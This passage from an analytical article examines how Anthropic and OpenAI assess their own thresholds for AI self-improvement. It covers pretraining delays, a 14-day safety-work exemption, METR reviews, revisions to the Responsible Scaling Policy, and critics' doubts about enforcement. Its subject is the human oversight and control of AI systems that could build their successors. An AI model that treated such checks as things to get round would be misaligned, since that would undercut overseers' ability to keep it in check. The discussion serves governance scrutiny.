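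The delay seems to have had practical results. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but it suggests a large backlog in systems where AI agents were already doing much of the work. Anthropic had also held back full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones.

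These steps went further than some readers had expected. In October, thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. The delays of six weeks and 14 days were small, but Anthropic accepted both without waiting for its competitors.

### What critics made of the measures

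Tech Trenches objected mainly that nobody outside Anthropic could verify either measure. Outsiders never saw the original date for pretraining and will not see when it starts, and Anthropic decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. Tech Trenches still believed that the company had delayed something, because a false prospectus would carry legal risk, but doubted that the delay cost much. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the products that brought in revenue that quarter were not delayed.

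The 14-day rule's exemption for safety work is a more specific weakness, because much work could serve either safety or capabilities. A tool that finds errors in training data, for instance, could remove examples of deception and also make the model better at mathematics. Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge which work is safety work, but according to Tech Trenches he did not propose that anyone check compliance or publish a log. This should be fairly easy to fix, since METR already has staff inside Anthropic with access to internal tools, and they could examine a record of which jobs used the new model during the two weeks.

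thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed the call for independently audited risk reports but did not see what would give the audits any force. Mowshowitz also thought the promise of employee-like access for evaluators had "not entirely survived contact with reality", because companies have intellectual property to protect. Amodei had written that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz wanted to know how the company would find that out. Meeting the threshold does not answer this, since the threshold measures speed and Anthropic's own conclusion in August was that risks could be low at nearly twice the usual pace.

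### OpenAI's verdicts

In September, OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to be below High for self-improvement. In November, it used the same five tests and rated GPT-6.2 Astra High. The newer model was much better at speeding up training on a single chip.

OpenAI's staff survey allows a rough check on the November rating. The share of their team that respondents said they would give up to keep their agents implies that the agents add the equivalent of about two thirds of a colleague per person. That is close to the High threshold if the mid-career assistant in OpenAI's definition is worth somewhat less than an average team member. However, the trade was only hypothetical.

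The new rating did not bring OpenAI near the halt that its framework requires at Critical. OpenAI went further in a public statement on 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, saying that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it and asking every frontier company to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches noted that the statement contained no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

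### Companies as their own judges

It is hard to infer from Anthropic's commercial interests whether it would declare a threshold crossed too early or too late. Being close to self-improving AI makes the company attractive to investors, and Mowshowitz read "closing the loop" as the core of the business plan in its prospectus. But declaring a threshold crossed can also invite regulation and costly safeguards.

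How demanding the safeguards are may better predict when a developer declares a threshold met. Anthropic declared one met nine months after removing most of the consequences that, in GovAI's view, had discouraged it from doing so. OpenAI gave its first High rating at a level that mainly requires security and reporting. Both cases fit GovAI's argument, but they are weak evidence for it because the models became much more capable over the same months.

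Anthropic's internal check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in its governance. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, but thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. METR still reviewed the section on automated research, as part of a larger assessment that Anthropic had invited it to do. The Trust's independence is also limited, because the founders and employees together can overrule it, according to the prospectus.

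In the spring, Anthropic gave METR some extra documents for an outside review and redacted nothing. In the autumn, it gave METR far more information but redacted most of the key evidence. As a result, the public learned more about METR's opinion in November than in May, but less about the reasons for it.

### Rules revised close to the threshold

Anthropic has repeatedly changed its rules shortly before they would have applied. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed "warning sign evaluations" it had also promised. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the old system. The company had recorded the change in a marked-up copy of the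 policy but not in the main version history.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework removed the promise to pause. It also removed the AI R&D-4 threshold, just as it was getting hard to rule out that models had reached it. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, published by Tech Trenches, quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that such commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches accepted Kaplan's logic but was alarmed that the promise had lasted only until it became a disadvantage.

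Version 3.4, the revision closest in time to a possible crossing of the threshold, took effect on 8 July 2026, one week before the date on which METR thinks Anthropic may plausibly have crossed it. It added the historical baseline, which can only make the acceleration test harder to meet. On METR's central estimates for October, however, the change made no difference, because Anthropic would also have fallen short of a doubling under the previous wording.

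One innocent explanation for this timing is that ambiguities in a phrase like "compress two years of progress" matter only when progress gets close to that rate. Some of the changes also made the threshold easier to meet, such as the addition of a substitution test in April. But the company that benefits from a change also writes it. One remedy would be to publish a verdict under both the old and the new wording whenever the rules change, so that readers could see whether the revision altered the result. For AI R&D-4, this would have meant continuing to report whether the newest Claude could do an entry-level researcher's job.

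Anthropic wrote in its November filing that it does not expect to be able to safely let Claude build successive frontier models entirely by itself, without meaningful human oversight or understanding. It may therefore revise its policy again to keep people in charge of frontier development, according to Infobae. Unlike the present threshold, such a rule could restrict how Anthropic uses its models even when they can do the work alone.
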